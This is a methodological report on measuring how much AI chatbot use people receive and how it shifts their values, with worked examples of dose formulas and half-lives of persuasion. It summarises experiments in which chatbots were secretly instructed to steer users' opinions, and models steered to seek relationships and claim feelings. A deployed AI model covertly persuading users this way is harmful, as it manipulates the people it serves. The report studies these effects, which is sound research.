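The figures differ so much mainly because the studies counted different things. Huang and colleagues counted replies that relied more on interpretation than on facts, which would include feedback on an essay's style. Counting only severe delegation would exclude nearly every conversation in which someone talks through a moral problem. The 22% is probably high for ordinary users, because Cheng and colleagues recruited people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters.

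Most of the figures are also shares of conversations, but measuring a dose requires shares of messages. If a moral dilemma takes forty messages and a factual question takes two, value-laden content will make up a larger share of messages than of conversations.

The share of political conversations also changes with events. On Election Day in November 2026, about 10% of US Claude conversations touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A researcher who collected only that week's logs would overestimate many people's usual political use.

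Researchers can't use any of these averages to measure an individual's dose. If they assumed that 5.75% of everyone's messages were value-laden, each person's dose would be 5.75% of their message count, and people would rank in the same order as they do by message count. The actual share of value-laden messages varies widely with what people use AI for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. To measure content, researchers need to classify each person's own messages.

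### The content-weighted dose

Once each message has a label, the researcher can give it a weight and add up the results:

content-weighted dose = sum over all messages of (weight × amount)

The amount can be one per message, the number of words read in the reply, or the minutes spent. The simplest weights are 1 for value-laden messages and 0 for neutral ones. With these weights and an amount of one per message, the dose is the number of value-laden messages.

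| Invented user | Hours | Neutral messages | Value-laden messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 240 | 950 | 10 |
| Advice-seeker | 48 | 720 | 720 |
| Lapsed user | 96 | 540 | 60 |
| Search reader | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the three chatbot users by value-laden messages reverses their ranking by hours. The programmer has about one seventy-fifth as many value-laden messages as the advice-seeker. The value shifts invented earlier for these users correlate at 0.98 with value-laden messages and at −0.85 with hours.

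Someone who only reads AI summaries in search results has a dose of zero when dose is counted in messages. If it were counted in words read, a summary about the ethics of eating meat would add to their dose.

Weights can also take values between 0 and 1, for instance to count a request for a verdict more than a request for help in thinking. Some weak evidence supports this. In an experiment where 520 people discussed a personal decision, those who asked for at least one verdict changed their leaning more than those who didn't (1.16 against 0.89 on the study's scale). But people who were initially less certain may have been more likely both to ask for a verdict and to change their minds. The experiment also measured people's leaning on a single decision, which can change while their values stay the same.

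### What labelling errors do to one person's dose

Classification errors affect people differently, depending on how much neutral content they have. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of value-laden messages but also wrongly flags 5% of neutral ones. These rates are invented. The expected count is then:

counted messages = 0.90 × value-laden messages + 0.05 × neutral messages

The advice-seeker's dose falls slightly, from 720 to 684, while the lapsed user's rises from 60 to 81. The programmer's rises from 10 to 56 because false positives among the 950 neutral messages far outnumber the real cases. An error rate that looks small across the whole sample can therefore make one person's measured dose nearly six times its true value.

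A longer record would not solve this, since it would contain more neutral messages for the classifier to wrongly flag. Some false positives may also cluster in certain people. If a classifier relies too much on topic, it will overestimate the dose for someone who often mentions their partner, even if they only ask for restaurant bookings.

### Should neutral content count for nothing?

The argument for giving neutral messages a weight of zero can be set out like this:

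1. A conversation changes a person's values only by giving them reasons, judgments or examples that bear on those values.
2. Neutral exchanges contain none of these.
3. Neutral exchanges therefore have no effect on values.
4. Including exchanges with no effect makes the dose a worse measure of what matters.
5. Neutral exchanges should therefore have a weight of zero.

The fourth step is the easiest to accept. If neutral messages have no effect, a dose measure that includes them mostly reflects how much people code or look things up, and the programmer's 950 neutral messages would obscure the ten that matter.

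The second step depends on where a researcher draws the line between value-laden and neutral content. A coding assistant may consistently favour speed over accessibility for disabled users, or a history answer may describe an empire mainly through its achievements. Tone can also matter, if a model praises every plan a user brings to it. Huang and colleagues removed the more objective conversations before looking for values, so their figures don't show how often this happens in neutral exchanges.

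The first step is open to doubt because people may also develop habits of deference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that expectations from factual uses of AI may carry over into personal uses. Someone who has received hundreds of correct answers about spreadsheets may be more willing to trust the same system about a divorce. Among the people who donated their histories, the odds that a subjective personal question included a request for a verdict rose by about 40% a year, while their total number of messages doubled each year. This is consistent with growing deference, but the models also changed over those years, and requests for a verdict did not clearly grow as a share of all messages.

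If deference works this way, giving neutral messages a small weight would be the wrong correction, because neutral use would multiply the effect of value-laden use rather than add to it. The programmer's neutral messages would increase the effect of the other ten, but someone with only neutral use would show no shift.

The model's behaviour can also affect how many value-laden messages a person sends. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a flattering, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Requests for a verdict made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, but they mean that a dose weighted by content partly reflects how the AI responded earlier.

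Researchers can check how much the ranking depends on giving neutral messages zero weight by trying other weights. If each neutral message counted for more than about 0.12 of a value-laden one, the programmer would rank above the lapsed user. The advice-seeker would stay first unless a neutral message counted for more than three value-laden ones. The advice-seeker's position is therefore fairly safe, but the order of the other two depends on an assumption about the weight that logs alone can't confirm.

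Another option is to keep the two counts separate and estimate a slope for each:

value shift = constant + (slope 1 × value-laden messages) + (slope 2 × neutral messages)

Estimating a separate slope for neutral messages avoids having to choose their weight in advance. A slope near zero would support leaving them out, although it could also mean that neutral and value-laden use only have an effect in combination. A clearly positive slope would be harder to interpret, since people who use AI heavily for neutral tasks may differ in age, work and education from those who don't. Experiments that assign people to neutral conversations avoid that problem.

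## Experiments that assign the amount or kind of exposure

When a researcher assigns exposure at random, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference comes from the assignment or from chance. This reasoning applies only to what the researcher assigned, such as the topic of conversation, and not to what people chose, such as how long to talk.

Researchers usually report results in standard deviations because their outcome scales differ. An effect of 0.5, often written d = 0.5, means two groups' averages differ by half the typical spread between people. The outcomes range from loneliness to moral judgement, and only one experiment used a questionnaire about general values.

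### Taking AI away

Few experiments assign the amount of AI use. One way is to pay people to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 American ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty such assistants. The one-day group was the control. Because its members were also asked to abstain, both groups had similar expectations and reasons to stay in the study.

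Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group, and people met others in person more often. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey.

The benefit of stopping had almost no relation to how much time people usually spent with AI each day (a coefficient of 0.002), though we'd expect the heaviest users to benefit most if hours of use were making people lonely. The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The researchers suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time, but they did not assign the age of the account, and early adopters may differ from newcomers in other ways. The daily times were people's own estimates, and the study had no very light users because everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least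 15 minutes a day to take part.

This design tests what happens when current exposure stops. Someone who had adopted a new moral outlook from a chatbot would probably not lose it in two weeks, so a similar study could find no effect on values even if earlier use had changed them.

Other trials, such as the one by Fang and colleagues, set a minimum amount of exposure and assign the content. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which uses data from their trial, the personal and non-personal groups received a specific prompt to discuss each day, while the open-ended group chose their own topics. Because the trial set only a minimum, it controlled the amount of exposure loosely in all three groups.

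### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned what a chatbot would argue and recorded how often it got the chance. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

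- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

The outcome was the average response to three questions about UBI, which 2,566 people answered at the end of the eight weeks. The questions were mostly about policy, but one was close to a question about values. It asked whether every citizen should have a guaranteed income to live on, even if they don't work.

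Participants in the hidden-persuasion group had 92,308 sessions, or about 65 each. The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. Some mentions were too vague to count as persuasion, and a classifier found that only 44% of the group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered UBI, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform for everyone. They estimate that reaching 60% of the group without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

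| Average per person | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the persuading chatbot | 65 | 1 |
| Conversations that mentioned UBI | 2.2 | 1 |
| Conversations that argued the assigned side | 1.2 | 1 |
| Shift towards that side, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The hidden persuasion shifted people's answers by 0.05 points on the five-point scale, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.49. The 95% confidence interval for the hidden persuasion runs from about zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so the true effect may be smaller.

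Total use greatly overstates the relevant dose here. The average person had 65 conversations, of which about 1.2 argued the assigned side. Dividing the shift of 0.034 standard deviations by all 65 gives about 0.0005 per conversation, while dividing it by 1.2 gives about 0.028 per persuasive conversation. Total use may also fail to rank people correctly by relevant dose, because the chatbot had more chances to raise UBI with someone who talked about jobs and money than with someone who talked about recipes.

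### The effect on people the chatbot reached

The shift of 0.034 is an average over everyone in the hidden-persuasion group, including people the chatbot never tried to persuade. To estimate the effect on those it did, the researchers divided this average by the rise in exposure that the assignment caused:

effect on people reached = effect of assignment ÷ rise in the share reached

Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067, and the researchers' figure from unrounded numbers is 0.068. If the chatbot reaches 51 of 100 people and the other 49 don't move, the 51 must move by an average of 0.067 to produce the overall average of 0.034.

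The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions affected opinions only through conversations that argued the assigned side. If vaguer mentions of UBI also changed opinions, the result of 0.068 is too high.

Still, 0.068 is about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so the rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the gap.

The researchers also checked whether people's opinions shifted further when the chatbot had more opportunities to persuade them. To estimate those opportunities, they took the opening turns of each person's conversations from before the experiment, replayed them under the hidden instructions, and counted how often the chatbot would have raised UBI. They could then compare treated and untreated people with similar counts. Comparing people only by how often UBI came up could have been misleading, because those who raise economic topics more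 often may differ in other ways that affect their opinions.

In the hidden-persuasion group, the third of people with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The effect on opinions was no larger in the top third than in the bottom third. This is weak evidence that extra persuasive conversations do nothing, because at 0.028 standard deviations per conversation, one more would add only about 0.03, and the study's estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference that small.

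### Potency

Counting persuasive conversations gives each one the same weight, although some contain much more argument than others. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the median number of words in sentences about UBI was 54 in hidden-persuasion conversations and 212 in open ones.

Counting words would explain some of the difference in effect, but not all of it. An average of 2.2 mentions at 54 words each comes to roughly 120 words over eight weeks. That is more than half the length of the open argument, yet the mentions had only about a tenth of the effect.

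Attention may explain some of the remaining difference. The hidden instructions limited the chatbot to one or two sentences while the person was trying to do something else. In the open conversation, UBI was the whole subject and people could answer the arguments. Timing may matter too. The open group gave their opinions immediately afterwards, and the hidden persuasion looked stronger among people who'd had a chat that gave the chatbot an opportunity for it in the previous 24 hours.

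Potency also depends on the model and the person. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5 (standard errors of about 0.1). In the main experiment, the open conversation moved supporters of UBI by 0.42 and opponents by 0.22.

Experiments like this can supply the weights for a content-weighted dose without using the outcome under study. By these figures, one open persuasive conversation would count as much as about 13 hidden ones (0.36 ÷ 0.028). But the weights come from a single policy that few Americans feel strongly about, and from paid participants who knew they might encounter persuasion. A weighted dose also assumes that effects add up from one conversation to the next, which the experiment couldn't confirm.

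### Conversations that take no side

A chatbot can affect people's answers about their values even without trying to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current city. After reading each dilemma, people wrote advice and answered a different third of a 57-item values questionnaire.

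Only the second dilemma involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and 50 to read a fixed AI-written text about it. They told the models to help people reason without recommending an action or advocating any value.

The outcome was the weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Relative to the readers, all three conversation groups moved towards personal values, by d = 0.37 with Gemini, 0.46 with Claude and 0.51 with ChatGPT. Most of the change came from values related to personal success. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the readers were close to zero.

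The control group also read AI-written text about the same dilemma, so reading such text can't explain the difference. The extra time might explain it, since the second task took the conversation groups 12 to 14 minutes and the control group about 9. The amount of text people received from the models did not predict how far they moved, although the sample was too small to detect a weak relation.

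### Conversations that push a verdict

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that directed chats had a lasting effect and neutral chats had none, which at first seems to be the opposite result. The researchers asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9, including one in which a manager promotes a relative who does her job poorly.

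After each rating, people talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the events, the chatbot had hidden instructions to push the rating down if it was above 5 and up if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats. People then rated the event again, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

| Kind of chat | People | Rating before | Rating just after | Rating two weeks later |
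|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The two-week result is less certain than the immediate one because of regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, because extreme ratings are partly due to chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, so this tendency would look like successful persuasion.

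The researchers tested for regression to the mean by splitting the unrelated-topic ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither set changed immediately, so regression can't explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, the control ratings that had started high fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed where they were, so the gap between them narrowed. The researchers compared the first rating with the second, and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, so we can't tell from these tests how much of the gap was left after two weeks.

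### How both results can hold

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they used different kinds of neutral conversation. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots were neutral about what to do but discussed a conflict between personal and social values throughout. Teng and colleagues' neutral chatbot avoided morality altogether. A balanced discussion of the manager's decision might have changed people's ratings, but Teng and colleagues didn't test one.

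The studies also measured different outcomes. Teng and colleagues asked about the same event each time, so people could remember the argument, or their own last answer, and repeat it. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities after a new dilemma, which may have brought other values to mind. A conversation could plausibly make personal success seem more important for a few minutes, while an argument about one manager changes people's judgment of that manager for weeks. Neither effect would be a lasting change in a person's general values.

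The null result for chats about pets is some evidence that neutral content should get little or no weight, at least over five minutes. The other results suggest that value-laden conversations shouldn't all get the same weight, since a conversation that argues for a verdict may have a more lasting effect than one that sets out considerations.

Temporary shifts in people's answers can also distort survey results. Heavy users are more likely than light users to have talked to a chatbot shortly before filling in a questionnaire. Even if each conversation shifts their answers for only a few minutes, heavy users could appear to have different values from light users. Researchers can check for this by recording when each person last used AI.

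### Effects that rise and then fall

A stronger exposure doesn't always have a larger effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a model sought a personal relationship with its user. At each stage of processing, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. The researchers used pairs of warm and formal replies to train another list, a steering vector, and added it to the activations at one stage:

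steered activations = original activations + (multiplier × steering vector)

They used five multipliers, from −1 to +1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it was very warm and talked as if it had its own feelings and experiences. In a check with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model seemed rose steadily with the multiplier, while its replies stayed coherent. In simulated tests, the steering also held when a user asked the model to change its manner, whereas written instructions often did not.

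In this report's terms, the multiplier may change the potency of an exposure rather than its amount, because two people can each talk for ten minutes at different multipliers.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, participants given relationship-seeking versions rated the model 7.4 points more engaging than those given relationship-avoiding versions did. They were also 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and 5.8 points more likely to want AI companionship in future. All three effects peaked at a multiplier of about +0.5 and were smaller at +1.

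A dose-response curve that changes direction like this is called non-monotonic. A single slope describes it badly, as these invented scores show:

| Multiplier | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment score | 40 | 43 | 47 | 50 | 45 |

The best-fitting straight line through these points rises by 3.4 per unit of the multiplier, so it predicts the highest score at +1, but the actual score is lower there than at +0.5. Researchers who tested only +0.5 and +1 would conclude that stronger relationship-seeking reduces attachment, while those who tested only −1 and +0.5 would conclude that it increases attachment.

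The exact position of the real peak is uncertain because +0.5 was the only setting tested between the model's usual behaviour and the maximum. The shape of the curve also depends on the outcome. Belief that AI systems are really conscious rose roughly linearly with the multiplier. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas, but the researchers left those results for a separate paper, so this one doesn't include a curve for moral views.

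### Repeated sessions

The same trial gives reason to doubt that every session has an equal effect, since a gap in engagement narrowed over repeated sessions while sadness grew. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions.

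Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had only one session. After four weeks of conversations in the first trial, people with relationship-seeking versions scored 4.9 points higher on belief that AI is conscious. In the single-session trial the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

This suggests that the belief takes repeated exposure to form, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, although both trials drew on the same pool. The single-session group also answered the questions about a month after their only conversation, whereas the other group answered at the end of four weeks of regular use. One session might therefore have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it.

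### Different models over time

The potency of an hour of use can also change as companies release new models. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 the same 100 prompts and had another model score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at a multiplier of about 0.28.

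An hour with a 2023 model is therefore not the same exposure as an hour with a 2025 model. If one person used AI for 100 hours in 2023 and another for 100 hours in 2025, their doses in hours would be equal, but on this trend the second person's models would score about 1.9 points higher. The newer hours wouldn't necessarily have more effect, because if attachment peaks near +0.5, it would rise and then fall as models became steadily warmer.

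Researchers can reduce this problem by recording which model produced each reply and comparing people who used the same models in the same months. The problem is harder to avoid when comparing long-time users with newcomers. In Zhao and colleagues' study, for example, people with older accounts may have used earlier versions of ChatGPT that newer users never used.

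## Cumulative and recency-weighted doses

The lapsed user spent 96 hours with AI, twice as many as the advice-seeker, but all of those hours were at least 12 weeks before the final questionnaire. Which of the two has the larger dose depends on how much old use counts. The same question arises when dose is measured in messages, words read or value-laden messages.

### Four ways of handling time

- The cumulative dose is all of a person's exposure since a chosen starting date.
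- The current dose is their exposure around the time of the outcome, such as their hours in the final week.
- The peak dose is their highest exposure in any one short period.
- A recency-weighted dose adds up all their exposure but counts recent exposure for more.

The idea of a peak dose comes from workplace safety. *Peak Inhalation Exposure Metrics Used in Occupational Epidemiologic and Exposure Studies* explains that a short burst of a harmful gas can overwhelm the body's defences, and that a yearly total would hide such a burst. It also points out that researchers often choose a summary measure based on the data they have rather than on how the harm occurs.

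Some AI studies record only how long a person has been a user, for instance from the age of their account. *What to Do When Accumulated Exposure Affects Health* warns that duration can show a trend in the wrong direction if the people with the most intense exposure are also exposed for the shortest time. This can happen in a factory where new workers get the dirtiest jobs and soon leave. Among the invented users, the advice-seeker has used AI for twice as many weeks as the lapsed user but for half as many hours.

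### One formula for most of them

Cumulative, current and recency-weighted doses are all versions of a weighted sum:

dose = sum over past weeks of (weight for that week × exposure in that week)

*Time-varying associations between an exposure history and a subsequent health outcome* applies this kind of sum to health outcomes that researchers measure repeatedly, as they would with a values questionnaire. The choice of weights determines the kind of dose:

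- A weight of 1 for every week gives the cumulative dose.
- A weight of 1 for the last few weeks and 0 for earlier ones gives a fixed window. A window of one week gives the current dose.
- Weights that shrink by the same proportion each week give exponential decay, where weight = 0.5^(weeks ago ÷ half-life).

The peak dose doesn't fit the formula, because the week that counts differs from person to person.

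With a half-life of four weeks, an hour in the final week counts in full, one four weeks earlier counts as half an hour, and one eight weeks earlier as 15 minutes. The 24 weekly weights add up to about 6.19, so the programmer's dose is 10 × 6.19, or 61.9 weighted hours, and the advice-seeker's is 2 × 6.19, or 12.4. The lapsed user's most recent week of use has a weight of 0.125, and the weights for their 12 weeks of use add up to 0.69, so their dose is 8 × 0.69, or 5.5.

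| Dose in hours | Programmer | Advice-seeker | Lapsed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 240 | 48 | 96 |
| Current (week 24) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Peak week | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Last four weeks | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Half-life of 4 weeks | 61.9 | 12.4 | 5.5 |
| Half-life of 12 weeks | 133.6 | 26.7 | 35.6 |

The programmer stays first or joint first throughout, but the advice-seeker and the lapsed user swap places. Those two would tie at a half-life of about 7.6 weeks. The search reader has no recorded hours, so their dose is zero under any weighting.

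Researchers can combine these recency weights with the earlier content weights. With a four-week half-life, the advice-seeker has about 186 weighted value-laden messages, the lapsed user 3.4 and the programmer 2.6.

Exponential decay also limits the dose a steady user can accumulate. The programmer's 61.9 weighted hours are already close to the limit of 62.9, so another ten years of the same use would add only one more weighted hour.

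This matters because the outcome is a change between two questionnaires. If effects fade and someone has used AI at the same rate for years, new effects only replace old ones, and we'd expect no further value shift. Under this theory, researchers should relate the value shift to the change in weighted dose between the questionnaires, which requires records of AI use from before the first one. The doses in the table can be used unchanged only if nobody used AI before week 1.

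### Matching the dose to a theory of change

| How AI use might change values | Suitable dose |
|---|---|
| Lasting learning: each exposure has a permanent effect | Cumulative dose |
| Fading persuasion: each effect wears off | Recency-weighted dose |
| Habituation: repeated exposures have less and less effect | Cumulative dose on a flattening scale, such as its logarithm |
| Threshold: only heavy use has an effect | Number of weeks above the threshold |
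| A single decisive conversation | Whether such a conversation took place |
| A change that sustains itself after use stops | Exposure up to an earlier date |

Habituation may apply to some outcomes and not others. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the extra appeal of relationship-seeking models shrank over repeated sessions, but sadness after conversations grew.

A threshold can make a small difference in use look like a large difference in dose. If only weeks with more than five hours counted, the programmer would have a dose of 24 weeks, the lapsed user 12 and the advice-seeker none.

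If one conversation can change a person's values, researchers may not be able to tell from a log which one it was. The peak dose is an imperfect stand-in because a decisive conversation need not be long. Researchers could instead estimate the chance that one occurred. Suppose each value-laden message had a 1 in 500 chance of setting off a lasting change. The chance of at least one would be 76% for the advice-seeker's 720 messages, 11% for the lapsed user's 60 and 2% for the programmer's 10. The advice-seeker has 12 times the messages of the lapsed user but only about seven times the chance, because a second decisive conversation would not add to this measure.

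In the self-sustaining case, AI use starts a process that continues without further use. A chatbot might persuade someone to volunteer at a food bank, whose values might then keep changing for months because of the people they meet there. Older exposure would then matter more than recent exposure, which has not had time to take effect. If a researcher counted only the first 12 weeks, the lapsed user's dose would be 96 hours and the advice-seeker's 24.

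### How quickly persuasion fades

To choose a half-life, researchers need evidence of how long the effects of a conversation last. Velez and colleagues collected some in a pilot before their main experiment. They randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot with hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid them to discuss the topic. The one-sided instructions moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101. If it faded exponentially, then:

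half-life = 3 weeks × log 2 ÷ log(0.168 ÷ 0.101) = about 4.1 weeks

This estimate is very uncertain. The two effects have standard errors of 0.037 and 0.040. Lowering the second effect by one standard error would give a half-life of about two weeks, and raising it by one would give about twelve weeks. The 95% interval for the drop between the two surveys just includes zero, so the data don't quite rule out an effect that didn't fade at all. Even two exact points could not establish the shape of the curve, because an effect that fell quickly in the first week and then stayed level could produce the same two survey results.

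Five later surveys help a little. The table compares all seven with a curve that has a half-life of exactly four weeks. The first effect is now 0.173 because the researchers standardised these results slightly differently.

| Weeks since first survey | Measured effect | Four-week half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.061 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
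| 8 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| About 9 | 0.027 | 0.036 |

Every measured effect is within one standard error of the curve. But from week 5 to week 8 the effect hardly changed, so a fast drop followed by a plateau fits about as well. The effects on individual beliefs also faded by different amounts. People in the one-sided group became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and about half of that effect remained eight weeks later. The effect on belief that heavy use harms young people had fallen by more than half by then.

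The main experiment, on universal basic income, also seems to show fading. Velez and colleagues found that the hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people who'd had a conversation with a natural opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 among those who'd had one in the seven days before it, and 0.034 among everyone.

The researchers caution against reading these differences as causal, because they assigned the chatbot's instructions but did not control when people talked about jobs or money. Someone with an opening in the last 24 hours probably raises such topics often, and so may have had a greater number of persuasive conversations, or may respond differently to them. The seven-day group also includes everyone in the 24-hour group. A second survey four weeks later would have directly tested whether the effect lasted, but the researchers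 cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

### A long tail

A larger follow-up points to a similar rate of fading in the first month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had UK adults discuss political issues for about nine minutes on average with chatbots that tried to persuade them. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, implying a half-life of three to three and a half weeks.

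A later study still found an effect after about ten months, when that rate would have left almost none. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people again 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10), and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original. An exponential curve through those two values has a half-life of about 15 weeks. The remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, but even 0.4 implies a half-life of almost nine weeks.

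The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly, which no single half-life can describe. A weight with a fading part and a permanent part would fit better:

weight = 0.86 × 0.5^(weeks ago ÷ 2.5) + 0.14

This leaves about 40% of an effect after a month and 14% after ten months. It gives the programmer 69.1 weighted hours, the lapsed user 14.4 and the advice-seeker 13.8. The lapsed user again ranks slightly above the advice-seeker, because a small permanent effect from each of 96 hours adds up. Their order therefore depends on the long-term part of the curve, which researchers know least about.

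How fast an effect fades also depends on the outcome. In another experiment in the 2026 study, AI conversations raised donations to a charity by 21.3% of a £1 bonus. When people received another bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

The warmth people feel towards political opponents after talking to a chatbot seems to fade within days. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity (2026)*, 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. A week later, most of the first group's extra warmth towards Republicans had faded, and the remaining effect was about 0.15 standard deviations.

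Other effects showed no fading over two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue (2026)* reports that the dialogue's effect on 400 people's humility about their own beliefs was 0.187 points both immediately afterward and 14 days later. But the 95% interval for the change between the two measurements runs from a loss of about 0.09 points to a gain of the same size. The effect could have fallen by almost half, so the data are consistent with a half-life only slightly longer than two weeks.

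The changes in moral judgement in the study by Teng and colleagues also lasted two weeks, though the earlier doubts about regression to the mean apply here. The same chats also changed how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, but that overall effect was gone by the follow-up. A half-life estimated for one moral question may therefore not apply to another, even when both concern the same event.

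These averages don't show what happens to individuals. If half of an effect remains after a month, everyone may have kept half of their change, or half the people may have kept all of it and the rest none. A weight of 0.5 would describe individuals well only in the first case.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from one conversation or a short series. A weighted sum assumes that each exposure fades at its own rate, whatever else the person has talked about since. But repetition might slow the fading, as it does when people revise for an exam, or people might tire of an argument they have already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) list this as a question for future work. The weekly surveys in the main experiment by Velez and colleagues showed no clear growth over time, but exposure was too rare to answer the question.

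### Estimating the weights from data

Instead of choosing the weights in advance, researchers can estimate them together with the effect of the exposure. The most direct way is a distributed-lag model, which gives each past week its own slope:

value shift = constant + (slope 0 × exposure this week) + (slope 1 × exposure one week ago) + …

For the invented users, this would mean 24 slopes. Most people's use in one week resembles their use in the next, so the effects of different weeks are hard to separate, and the estimated slopes may jump from positive to negative. Researchers usually deal with this by requiring the slopes to follow a smooth curve.

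Much of this work began with industrial hazards. Thomas (1983), in *Statistical methods for analyzing effects of temporal patterns of exposure*, used data on asbestos, smoking and lung cancer to compare two ways of accounting for the timing of exposure. One added measures such as duration and age at exposure to a standard analysis, and the other fitted a model of the disease process. Thomas revisited the subject in *Models for Exposure-Time-Response Relationships with Applications to Cancer Epidemiology* (1988).

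Drug researchers use a related method called weighted cumulative exposure. *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* (Kelly, Salter and Pratt, 2023) traces its development. An early version set the weights in advance from the drug's half-life in the body. Its developers then realised that the wrong weights could hide a real effect, and in 2009 Sylvestre and Abrahamowicz published a version that estimates the weights from the data. The researcher chooses how far back to look and fits a flexible curve of weights over that period, then repeats this with other periods and compares the fits using a score that penalises extra flexibility.

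The resulting curves can differ greatly between drugs. For the cancer drug bevacizumab, *Impact of time-varying cumulative bevacizumab exposures on survival* found that a 120-day period fitted better than one or two years, and that doses more than three weeks old had almost no weight. Kelly and colleagues describe a study of glucocorticoids, which are anti-inflammatory drugs, in which recent doses affected infection risk most but doses from two and a half years earlier still had some effect.

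Kelly and colleagues' review included 11 studies that compared estimated weights with simpler measures of dose. Estimated weights fitted better in ten of them and made no real difference in one. In two studies, weights set in advance fitted worse than simpler measures. However, the method's developers co-wrote more than half of the studies with estimated weights, and those studies typically had thousands of patients.

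The method could be less reliable for value shift. Kelly and colleagues warn that the curve becomes unstable when the effect is weak, and can follow random noise in the distant past, where data are sparse. Every study they reviewed that used a flexible curve also made the weights fall to zero at the end of the period. This constraint makes sense for a drug that leaves the body, but it would rule out lasting learning in advance.

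### Why steady users reveal little about timing

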